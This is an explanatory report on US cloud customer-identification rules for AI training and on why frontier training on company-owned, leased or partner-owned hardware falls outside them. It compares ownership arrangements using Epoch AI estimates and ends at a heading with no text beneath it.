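# How Cloud Customer-Identification Rules Miss AI Training on Company-Owned Hardware

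## What do cloud customer-identification rules require?

Customer-identification rules for cloud computing require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and keep a record of what they learn. They are also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking. In the United States, they were first meant to stop foreign hackers, who rent servers for an attack and drop them afterwards. More recently, researchers and officials have wanted them for artificial intelligence too, because training the most capable AI models takes an enormous amount of computing power and many developers rent it. President Donald Trump ordered such rules in January 2021, and President Joe Biden did so in October 2023. The Commerce Department published a draft in January 2024, but it has not become law.

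### Training, clusters and rented compute

The AI model behind a chatbot consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model's output is nonsense. The developer's software then runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. This process is called a training run, and it can last for months for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

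Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it is possible to count it. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, and FLOP/s is the number a machine can do each second. Compute is the general word for the computing power that goes into training or running a model. The size of a run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

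An Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used for training, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. A developer that ran 30,000 of them for 96 days at 40% of that peak would perform about 10^26 operations, a figure that also appears in the American rules. A single H100 working at the same rate would need almost 8,000 years.

A developer splits a training run over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results so that they all work from the same updated weights. A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for this. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that developers prefer one large connected cluster to the same chips scattered over several data centers. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a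 research group. Their paper is the fullest early design for customer identification in AI.

A developer can buy a cluster or rent one from a cloud company under an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The cloud company houses, powers and repairs the machines, while the customer connects to them over a network and installs whatever software it likes. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The run in the example above would use about 69 million chip-hours.

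Billing records make cloud companies look useful to a regulator. A provider knows which chips a customer had and for how long, and can use this to make a rough estimate of the number of operations without looking at the customer's data. The estimate will be too high for any one training run, because developers also experiment along the way. Egan and Heim put a customer's total use at perhaps two to four times what the final training takes. Billing records also don't show what the chips were doing, and training a model and serving a finished one to users can both occupy a great many chips. Privacy terms keep providers from looking at their customers' work, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look.

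### From bank accounts to chip-hours

American banks have had to know their customers for decades, chiefly under the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank must run a customer identification program and identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. It must also scrutinize higher-risk customers more closely, monitor accounts over time, and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, enforces these rules.

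Egan and Heim took two warnings from the banks' experience. First, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Second, customers then found ways to avoid being reported. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts across days and accounts. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A developer could try something similar by dividing a large computing project among several providers or shell companies.

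Their scheme for compute would check only customers whose total use passed a set number of FLOP. They suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level. Government and industry would revise the threshold as training methods improved. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access.

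A customer above the threshold would give the provider much of what a bank asks for: proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, a tax number, and the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity documents of key staff and beneficial owners. The provider would check these against government registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would then keep records of the customers it supplied or refused, and monitor for use that did not fit the stated purpose.

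Providers would also have to report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim listed possible signs of high risk, including being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than the current best models need. The regulator could also direct a provider to pause or end its supply to anyone in breach. Egan and Heim saw this as the great advantage of rented compute over exported chips, because a provider can cut off a rental at any point but nobody can call back a chip after it has left the country.

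Providers would find it much easier to establish a customer's identity than its purpose. A customer who wants thousands of scarce chips has to negotiate with a sales team well in advance, and the provider will already want to know who is paying. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well over it, with few close enough to evade it easily by splitting up their orders. But they conceded that a provider can collect a customer's statement about planned use without being able to confirm it.

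The 2023 paper assumed that most AI developers would rent compute, because they needed too much of it for building and maintaining their own data centers to be practical. It suggested that large technology companies that use their own compute internally might also monitor it and keep records, but left the idea to further research. It also said that existing presidential authority probably did not cover this, and that a new executive order would probably be necessary.

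### The executive orders of 2021 and 2023

The existing authority was Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021. The Federal Register text, *Executive Order 13984* (2021), does not mention AI. It describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and move to new machines before investigators can obtain records through the courts. Foreign resellers of American server access make the hackers even harder to trace.

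Trump ordered the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations within 180 days that would require US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account. Providers would also have to record the person's name, national identification number, address, contact details, and means and source of payment, along with the IP addresses from which the person used the account and the dates and times of use. If the Secretary found that a particular foreigner, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, the Secretary could take "special measures" by forbidding providers to serve them or setting conditions on the service.

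Commerce missed the deadline. It asked for public comment in September 2021, received 21 responses, and published no draft rules for more than two years after that.

By then Biden had added AI to the task. Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed Commerce to propose a reporting duty for US cloud providers. A provider would have to tell the government whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large model whose abilities might lend themselves to "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to send in the same reports through their US supplier. (Elsewhere in the order Biden placed a separate duty on companies to report large clusters in their possession.)

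Biden's interim definition used computing scale, rather than a test of what a model can do, to classify models as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

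### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

Commerce responded to both orders on January 29, 2024, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau, which also administers export controls, estimated that the rule would affect between about 25 firms (the main US cloud providers) and 1,837 (if every US telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services).

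The rules define an IaaS product as "a product or service offered to a consumer" that supplies "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the consumer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". This includes free trials and whole physical machines that a provider sets aside for one client. The bureau added that the consumer typically does not control most of the underlying hardware. A customer is "any individual or entity who contracts with an IaaS provider" to open or keep an account, and an account is "a formal business relationship".

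A foreign person is "a person that is not a United States person". The term "United States person" covers US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. The duties apply to United States persons who offer IaaS products, including American resellers. In response to industry comments, the bureau proposed to exempt the foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

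Every provider would need a written customer identification program. When someone applied for an account, the provider would first check whether the applicant and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner here is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. If everyone involved was a US person, the identification duties would end there, although the provider would have to use reasonable diligence before accepting the claim. The duties would continue for an American company with a foreign beneficial owner.

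The provider would collect a foreign applicant's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the locations where the applicant would use the service. An organization would also state where it was incorporated and who its beneficial owners were. The bureau dropped the national identification numbers that Trump's order had called for, saying that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Before opening the account, the provider would verify these details, through documents or another method it chose, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program would have to set out when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while checks continued, and when to close an account after checks failed. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

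Providers would certify their programs to the Commerce Department every year. They would also be responsible for their foreign resellers, and would have 30 days to drop a reseller after learning that it had not fixed a defective program.

Unlike Egan and Heim's design, these identity checks have no compute threshold, so even a foreigner renting a single cheap server would go through them. But they are narrower than that design for American customers, who would have to show only that they were American, even if they rented enough chips for a frontier model.

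The second duty, to report training, depends on the model's size. It would arise when a deal "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" led, or could lead, to the training of a large model with worrying cyber capabilities. The bureau left the technical criteria to later notices, which could include a compute threshold. A provider would have to report once it had knowledge of such a deal, which includes being aware of a high probability or willfully avoiding the facts. In one of the bureau's examples, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for the investor's computing infrastructure. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. In another example, an ordinary contract becomes reportable midway because the model turns out to be more capable than the parties had planned.

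The provider would have 15 calendar days to file its report. Besides the customer's identity, the report would give the estimated number of operations in the run, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the finished weights from theft. It would also list any unauthorized access to model weights or source code in the previous four years. Commerce could then ask for more information. A provider with a strong program against abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

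A training run could continue after a provider reported it. The proposal kept Trump's special measures, which still required a finding about malicious cyber activity. They could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the finding and would lapse after a year unless Commerce renewed them. Commerce could also recommend remedies to a provider, or examine a transaction under its existing powers over the technology supply chain. None of these powers amounts to the quick order to suspend service that Egan and Heim had in mind. Providers that broke the rules would face civil penalties of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, and willful violators could face criminal fines of up to $1 million or 20 years in prison.

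The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and no final rule is known to have followed by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, lists the document as "not yet enacted", but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the training reports. His own 2021 order, which directs Commerce to write the identity checks, still stands. Commerce's most recent step on remote access to chips instead uses export licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

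### California's SB 1047

The federal drafts all concern foreigners, partly because they rest on emergency powers over threats from abroad. California's legislature had no such limit when it passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. Most of the bill covered developers of very large models, but one section imposed a duty on anyone operating a computing cluster, which the bill defined by the same network speed and peak capacity as Biden's stopgap.

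The duty applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would need written procedures to establish the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would repeat these checks each time a returning customer used that much compute, before the use began. It would also log IP addresses and access times, keep its records for seven years, and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

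SB 1047 would have required operators to collect the same information from American and foreign customers. It would also have required them to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models, which the federal proposal did not require. These two requirements and its high threshold brought the bill closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than anything Commerce had drafted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

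## Who owns the computers that train frontier AI models?

Egan and Heim expected most AI developers to rent their compute, and two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the hardware they train on. But Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) train mainly on chips they own. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been arranging data centers outside the usual cloud contracts, but these arrangements have not made either company a large owner of hardware.

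### The world's AI chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. For example, a million seventh-generation TPUs, which are AI chips designed by Google, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By this measure, Epoch AI found that five American companies, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Epoch figures reported by longform.social. Google and Meta together therefore owned about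 a third of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI tracks who uses AI chips separately from who owns them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for xAI, which Epoch calls SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent, account for 48% of the total of about 6.1 million, and the three labs that belong to hardware owners account for 52%. The estimates are too rough to show which group had more, but each clearly had a large share.

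The five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, image and video models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The five labs' totals also cover much more than training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its products. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers, by the estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

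### How Epoch makes its estimates

Companies seldom publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from the revenue of chip makers such as Nvidia. It works out how many chips they sold and divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much of this comes from each company. Epoch then compares the result with each buyer's total capital spending. For example, when it assumed that Meta still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center sales in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending appeared to fall during an AI building boom. Epoch considered this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of those sales to about 13%. It attributes all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

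Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates each developer's chip use with a different method. OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts that power into chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill by typical rental prices and gets 1.64 million.

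Epoch has weaker evidence for Anthropic. Its starting point is a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. For Google DeepMind, Epoch has to estimate how Google divides up its chips internally:

DeepMind's compute = chips Google owns × share already running × DeepMind's share of those

Multiplying the median inputs of 4.98 million H100-equivalents, 69% and 46% gives about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 46%, which is the share of Google's AI compute that DeepMind's models use, is mostly guesswork. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other. Epoch has so little evidence for Meta that it calls its assumption about the lab's share "vibe-sy".

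To show the uncertainty in its estimates, Epoch runs each calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and the range that holds 90% of the results. That range is 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. The ranges overlap, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

Which companies own the hardware is much more certain than how much they have, but ownership is sometimes unclear too. Epoch AI attributes chips to whoever appears to control them, without applying a strict legal test. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, and it sometimes credits a technology company with hardware that outside investors partly own.

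### Google, Meta and SpaceX: training on their own chips

Google comes closest to doing everything itself. It designs and owns many of the chips it uses, runs the data centers that house them, and trains its Gemini models there. It is also one of the largest cloud companies, so competitors, including Anthropic, use some of its chips. Google also rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, under a deal that began in October 2026.

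Meta has no cloud division and has historically used its chips only for its own work. It trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and built a cluster of 100,000 for later models. A cluster of that size could have completed the 10^26-operation run described earlier in about a month. About half of Meta's compute goes to recommending posts and advertisements. In 2025 Meta also started signing cloud contracts, including a $14.2 billion contract through 2031 with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, and a six-year, $10 billion contract with Google. Epoch doubts that much of this capacity was in use by the end of 2025. These contracts may make Meta more of a cloud customer over time. Outside investors will co-own Hyperion, a large data center that Meta is building. Meta may also lease data center space to other companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing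 $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reports that it was in talks with Anthropic in July 2026.

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute, chiefly in two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It had rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train an earlier model, Grok 2. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a cloud services agreement that runs to May 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Further deals through October brought the possible total to $120.5 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

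Colossus 1 therefore went from in-house to rented hardware without any chips changing owners. In mid-2026, SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own lab, more than the lab had used six months earlier, although some of that capacity has since gone to the deal with Google.

### Microsoft and Amazon: landlords with labs of their own

Microsoft and Amazon have AI labs, but Epoch considers them much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and assumes they use much less compute. The two companies matter here mainly because they supply compute to OpenAI and Anthropic.

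Some of the compute Microsoft rents to its customers belongs to smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave received 72% of its 2025 revenue from a single customer, which Epoch takes to be Microsoft. A developer with a Microsoft contract can therefore train on chips owned by a company with which it has no contract.

Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana is the best example of a partner-owned cluster, meaning one that its owner built or reserves for a single outside developer. Amazon built it for Anthropic, which Epoch presumes is its only or main user. The campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and added about 200,000 more H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026. Amazon has another large site in Mississippi that may also be reserved for Anthropic, but the evidence is weaker.

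### OpenAI and Anthropic: large developers that rent

According to Epoch's documentation, cloud partners own "virtually all" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. This is easy to miss because both companies announce data-center projects as if they were building them for themselves. Stargate, for example, is OpenAI's infrastructure program, but Oracle runs the only Stargate campus that was operating when Epoch wrote, in Abilene, Texas. Oracle generally leases its data-center buildings and spends most of its capital on the equipment inside, so a site like this can involve a landlord, a cloud company and an AI developer.

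OpenAI's other main suppliers are Microsoft and CoreWeave, and it has also signed with Google and Amazon. Anthropic long relied on Amazon and Google, added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026, and also has a large contract with Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to the amended filing, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused.

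Both companies' compute is growing so fast that the figures for the end of 2025 are already far too low. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and in May Epoch thought each company's compute could roughly quadruple over the year. But most of the capacity they are known to have added in 2026 is also rented.

### Have the deals of 2026 changed this?

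Anthropic has gone furthest in arranging data centers of its own, but it appears to be leasing far more than it buys. In November 2025, it announced a "$50 billion investment" in custom-built sites in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a data-center company (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement suggested that Anthropic would own the sites. In the first half of 2026, however, it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, while by June 30 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

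Under a new arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips directly, usually for five years, and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. Fluidstack provides development and operations services. The first of these sites opened in 2026, and Anthropic expects them to make up a growing share of its compute. Anthropic has a commercial reason for this shift, because its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it. It warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business by supplying it.

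Anthropic leases the chips in the main leasing deal for its data centers in several states. A company set up for the deal buys the TPUs with borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In early 2026, Epoch had expected Anthropic to buy a large number of TPUs itself. The leasing company has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google produce TPUs, guarantees $29 billion of it. Broadcom also finances the rent through $42 billion of notes, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

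The buildings also belong to other companies. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, will own and pay for a set of new American data centers that Anthropic will rent. TeraWulf, a data-center operator, has leased Anthropic a campus in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery due in 2027 and 2028. By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That figure includes years of future payments, so it is a poor measure of how much hardware Anthropic is using now. Anthropic also expects its own capital spending to rise, and might come to own more equipment.

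OpenAI's largest project is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). If completed, the campus would have more than five times the power capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The lease lasts 20 years, and Nvidia will back the financing for the first 5 gigawatts (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). Shortly before the deal, Hsiao (2026) described it in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* as completing OpenAI's shift from building compute to renting it.

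Even so, OpenAI may have more control in Ohio than an ordinary cloud customer. Under the terms being negotiated in June, it would control the computing equipment, with the first phase due in 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI рассматривает аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (2026). Control could mean ownership or a chip lease like Anthropic's. OpenAI has also discussed using a data center leased from SB Energy to house about 300 megawatts of chips of its own design, The Information reported in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips*. It would be more natural for OpenAI to own those chips, but a financing company could buy them and lease them to OpenAI, as happened with Anthropic's TPUs.

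So far, these projects have changed who supplies the two developers more than who owns the hardware. In a normal cloud contract, one company usually owns and maintains the chips, and the developer is its customer. Under Anthropic Direct, a leasing company owns the chips, a landlord owns the building, and a contractor runs the site for Anthropic. Whether any of these three counts as a cloud provider is a legal question that will matter more as the leases signed in 2026 take effect.

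### Chinese developers, and the arrangements compared

Like Google, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each have both an AI lab and a cloud business. Epoch doesn't estimate their compute separately, but it estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they can use more than they officially own.

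The table sets out the main arrangements as of late 2026. Where a company has many sites, it shows the usual pattern.

| Hardware | Who owns the chips | Who owns the building | Who operates the site | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers | Google | Mostly Google | Google | Google DeepMind, other Google services, cloud customers |
| Meta's data centers | Meta | Mostly Meta; shared with investors at Hyperion | Meta | Meta's AI lab and its recommendation systems |
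| Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft and smaller cloud companies | Microsoft and landlords | Microsoft and smaller cloud companies | OpenAI, other customers, Microsoft |
| Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 | SpaceX | Mostly SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX's AI lab, Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI (a startup) |
| Oracle's Stargate campus in Abilene | Oracle | A landlord | Oracle | OpenAI |
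| OpenAI's planned Ohio campus | Unclear; OpenAI expected to control them | SB Energy | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Direct | Leasing companies | Landlords and developers | Contractors such as Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Alibaba's and ByteDance's data centers in China | Mostly Alibaba and ByteDance | The companies and landlords | The companies and landlords | Their AI labs, other services, cloud customers |

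## Which training arrangements fall outside the rules, and why?

Under the Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024, a cloud company that rented chips to OpenAI or Anthropic would only have to check that its customer was American. No one would have to make even that check when Google, Meta or SpaceX trained a model on its own chips. The proposal is not in force, but its definitions are detailed enough to test against how developers actually get their computing power.

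The identity checks apply only when a US provider offers an IaaS product, a customer contracts with that provider for an account, and a foreigner is either the customer or one of its beneficial owners. The training reports also cover deals made on a foreigner's behalf, but only providers have to file these reports.

### An AI lab on its parent company's chips

Google is a provider because it sells cloud services, but it isn't selling anything when its own staff train Gemini on its own chips. In its commentary on the definition, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a consumer who "contracts with a third party to provide access to this hardware", but an in-house AI division has no third party to contract with.

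A lawyer could argue that a company's AI division is the company's customer, because the bureau's definition of an "entity" includes a "group" or "subgroup", which might describe the division. But a customer must contract with the provider, and a company can't normally make a contract with itself. An internal budget that divides chips among teams is not a "formal business relationship" in any ordinary sense. Even if the argument succeeded, the division would be part of an American company, and the checks would go no further.

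The rule would require Google to verify the identity of a student in Lisbon who rented one server, but it would not require any record of Google's own largest training run.

### A developer on chips it bought

Meta has historically had no cloud customers, so most of its training has involved no cloud provider. INCOMPAS (2024), a trade association for communications companies, calls data centers like Meta's enterprise data centers, "fully company-owned and used to process internal data". The company that sold the chips isn't a provider either, on any natural reading, because the buyer doesn't use them through an account with the seller.

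The identity checks apply only when somebody rents computing power, so even a foreign company that trained a model in Texas on chips it had bought would not trigger them.

Even a very broad reading of "IaaS product" would not cover a company that trains AI on its own hardware for its own use, because a product has to be offered to someone. The i2Coalition, which represents web hosts, data centers and similar businesses, complained in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the definition was vague enough to cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. But a blogging platform still serves people outside the company that runs it.

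The same machines can move in and out of the definition because the proposal's duties depend on a business relationship between a provider and a customer. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the site gained a provider, a service and a customer. Any computing capacity SpaceX keeps for its own lab is still outside the definition. A list of the accounts the proposal covers would therefore leave out large clusters that companies use only for their own work.

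An American developer that trains a large model for a foreign company might still have to report the run, even if it uses its own chips. In two of the bureau's examples, an American company agrees to train a large model for a foreign company and has to report it. However, the reporting duty applies to IaaS providers, and the bureau didn't explain why a company would count as one if it does the training itself and doesn't let the client run software on its machines.

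### An American developer on a partner-owned cluster

Amazon's Project Rainier campus meets the first two conditions because Amazon offers computing power and Anthropic has contracted for it. The length of the contract doesn't matter. Anthropic may be the only tenant, but the bureau's definition includes machines that a provider dedicates to one client.

The duty does not apply because Anthropic is American. Foreign beneficial owners could in principle change that, but even a foreign citizen who runs a company from San Francisco counts as a US person, because the term includes anyone located in the country. According to *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the same wording may cover many non-American companies with US operations, so a foreign developer with an American office might count as domestic too.

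Amazon's yearly certification to Commerce would give the number of its IaaS customers and describe the tools it uses to detect reportable training runs. Anthropic would be counted among those customers, but Commerce would receive no information about Anthropic's training. If Amazon had reserved the same campus for a French developer with no American presence, Amazon would have to verify that developer's identity and report any sufficiently large training run.

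Some rentals pass through more than one company. Microsoft, for example, supplies computing power to OpenAI but rents some of its chips from CoreWeave. Since American resellers count as providers, CoreWeave would not have to check beyond Microsoft, and Microsoft could stop checking once it had confirmed that OpenAI was American. No single company would have to record both who was training and whose chips they were using.

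### The developer's chips in someone else's building

Many companies rent space in a data center and install their own machines, an arrangement called colocation. A landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling is not offering "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", although selling network connections with the space could complicate this. One of the bureau's examples supports this reading. In it, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment housed in another firm's building, and the American company has to report the run, not the building's owner.

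INCOMPAS notes that colocation customers can also rent equipment from the data center's owner, in which case the owner may well be a provider for that equipment. The definition could then cover a rented cluster but not an identical customer-owned cluster in the same building.

Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases its chips and the buildings that house them, is harder to classify. The landlord is probably not a provider, for the reason just given. The contractor that runs the site probably isn't one either, because it supplies labor and expertise for machines that belong to someone else. The only other possible provider is the company that leases Anthropic the chips.

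The leasing company probably falls outside the definition of a provider, because the lease looks more like a way of paying for chips than a cloud service. The bureau described IaaS customers as renting servers "without having to assume the direct maintenance and operating costs", but Anthropic arranges the running of its sites itself and appears to control the hardware much as an owner would. There is a reasonable case for the opposite view, since Trump's 2021 order refers to foreign "lessees" of computing products, and the bureau included "unmanaged" products, for which the provider only has to make sure that the product is available. Because Anthropic is American, the answer would not affect the outcome under the 2024 proposal, but it would under a rule that covered domestic customers.

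### A subsidiary or joint venture that holds the hardware

A company may put its chips in a separate subsidiary, or share ownership with investors through a joint venture. Either arrangement can create the contract that is missing when a division uses its own company's machines. The bureau listed joint ventures as entities, and its definitions do not exclude service to a related company. If an American subsidiary supplied a cluster to its parent under a written services agreement, the subsidiary could be a provider and the parent its customer. There would be no service if the subsidiary only held legal title and the parent ran the machines.

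When there is a service, whether the rule applies depends on the nationality of the company using the chips. An American parent would be exempt. A separately incorporated British subsidiary that rented chips from its American parent would be a foreign customer, so the parent would have to verify its identity and report a large enough training run. But a British branch of the same American company would be exempt even if it did the same work on the same chips, because the bureau counts foreign branches as part of the US organization.

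If the foreign subsidiary owns the hardware instead, no duty arises because there is no provider. An American developer could train on a cluster in Norway owned by its Norwegian subsidiary without creating any duty under the proposal.

Foreign investors can trigger the full checks only if they own part of the customer. A joint venture that rented its cluster to an American developer would not have to run those checks on the developer, though its yearly certificate to Commerce would have to give the number and locations of its own foreign beneficial owners. If the venture was instead the customer, and a foreign individual held 25% of it, its provider would have to run the full checks. A foreign company or state fund with the same stake would not itself be a beneficial owner, because the bureau limited that term to individuals.

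The proposal does little to stop a company from choosing its structure to avoid the rules. The bureau's definition of a "transaction" includes arrangements designed to evade the special measures against foreign hackers, but no other kind of evasion.

### Three reasons for the gap

When Google or Meta trains on its own chips, the rules don't apply because nobody is renting the hardware, so there is no customer to identify. To cover this training, lawmakers would have to place a duty on whoever owns or operates the hardware. Lowering the compute threshold or extending the rule to every nationality would not be enough.

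Anthropic's use of Project Rainier and OpenAI's use of Oracle's campus in Texas are ordinary rentals by American customers. The proposal leaves them out only because it is aimed at foreign threats. A different law could include them with the same basic design.

Even if a law did include them, Amazon and Oracle would learn nothing from the identity checks, because they already know the customers they build campuses for. The same is true of large foreign developers, which the proposal does cover. An outsider can be sure of a frontier developer's identity but little else about it. Trump ordered the checks with hackers in mind, because their identities are unknown. Even for hackers, i2Coalition pointed out, a presidential advisory committee concluded in 2023 that the checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse.

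### Would it help to cover American customers?

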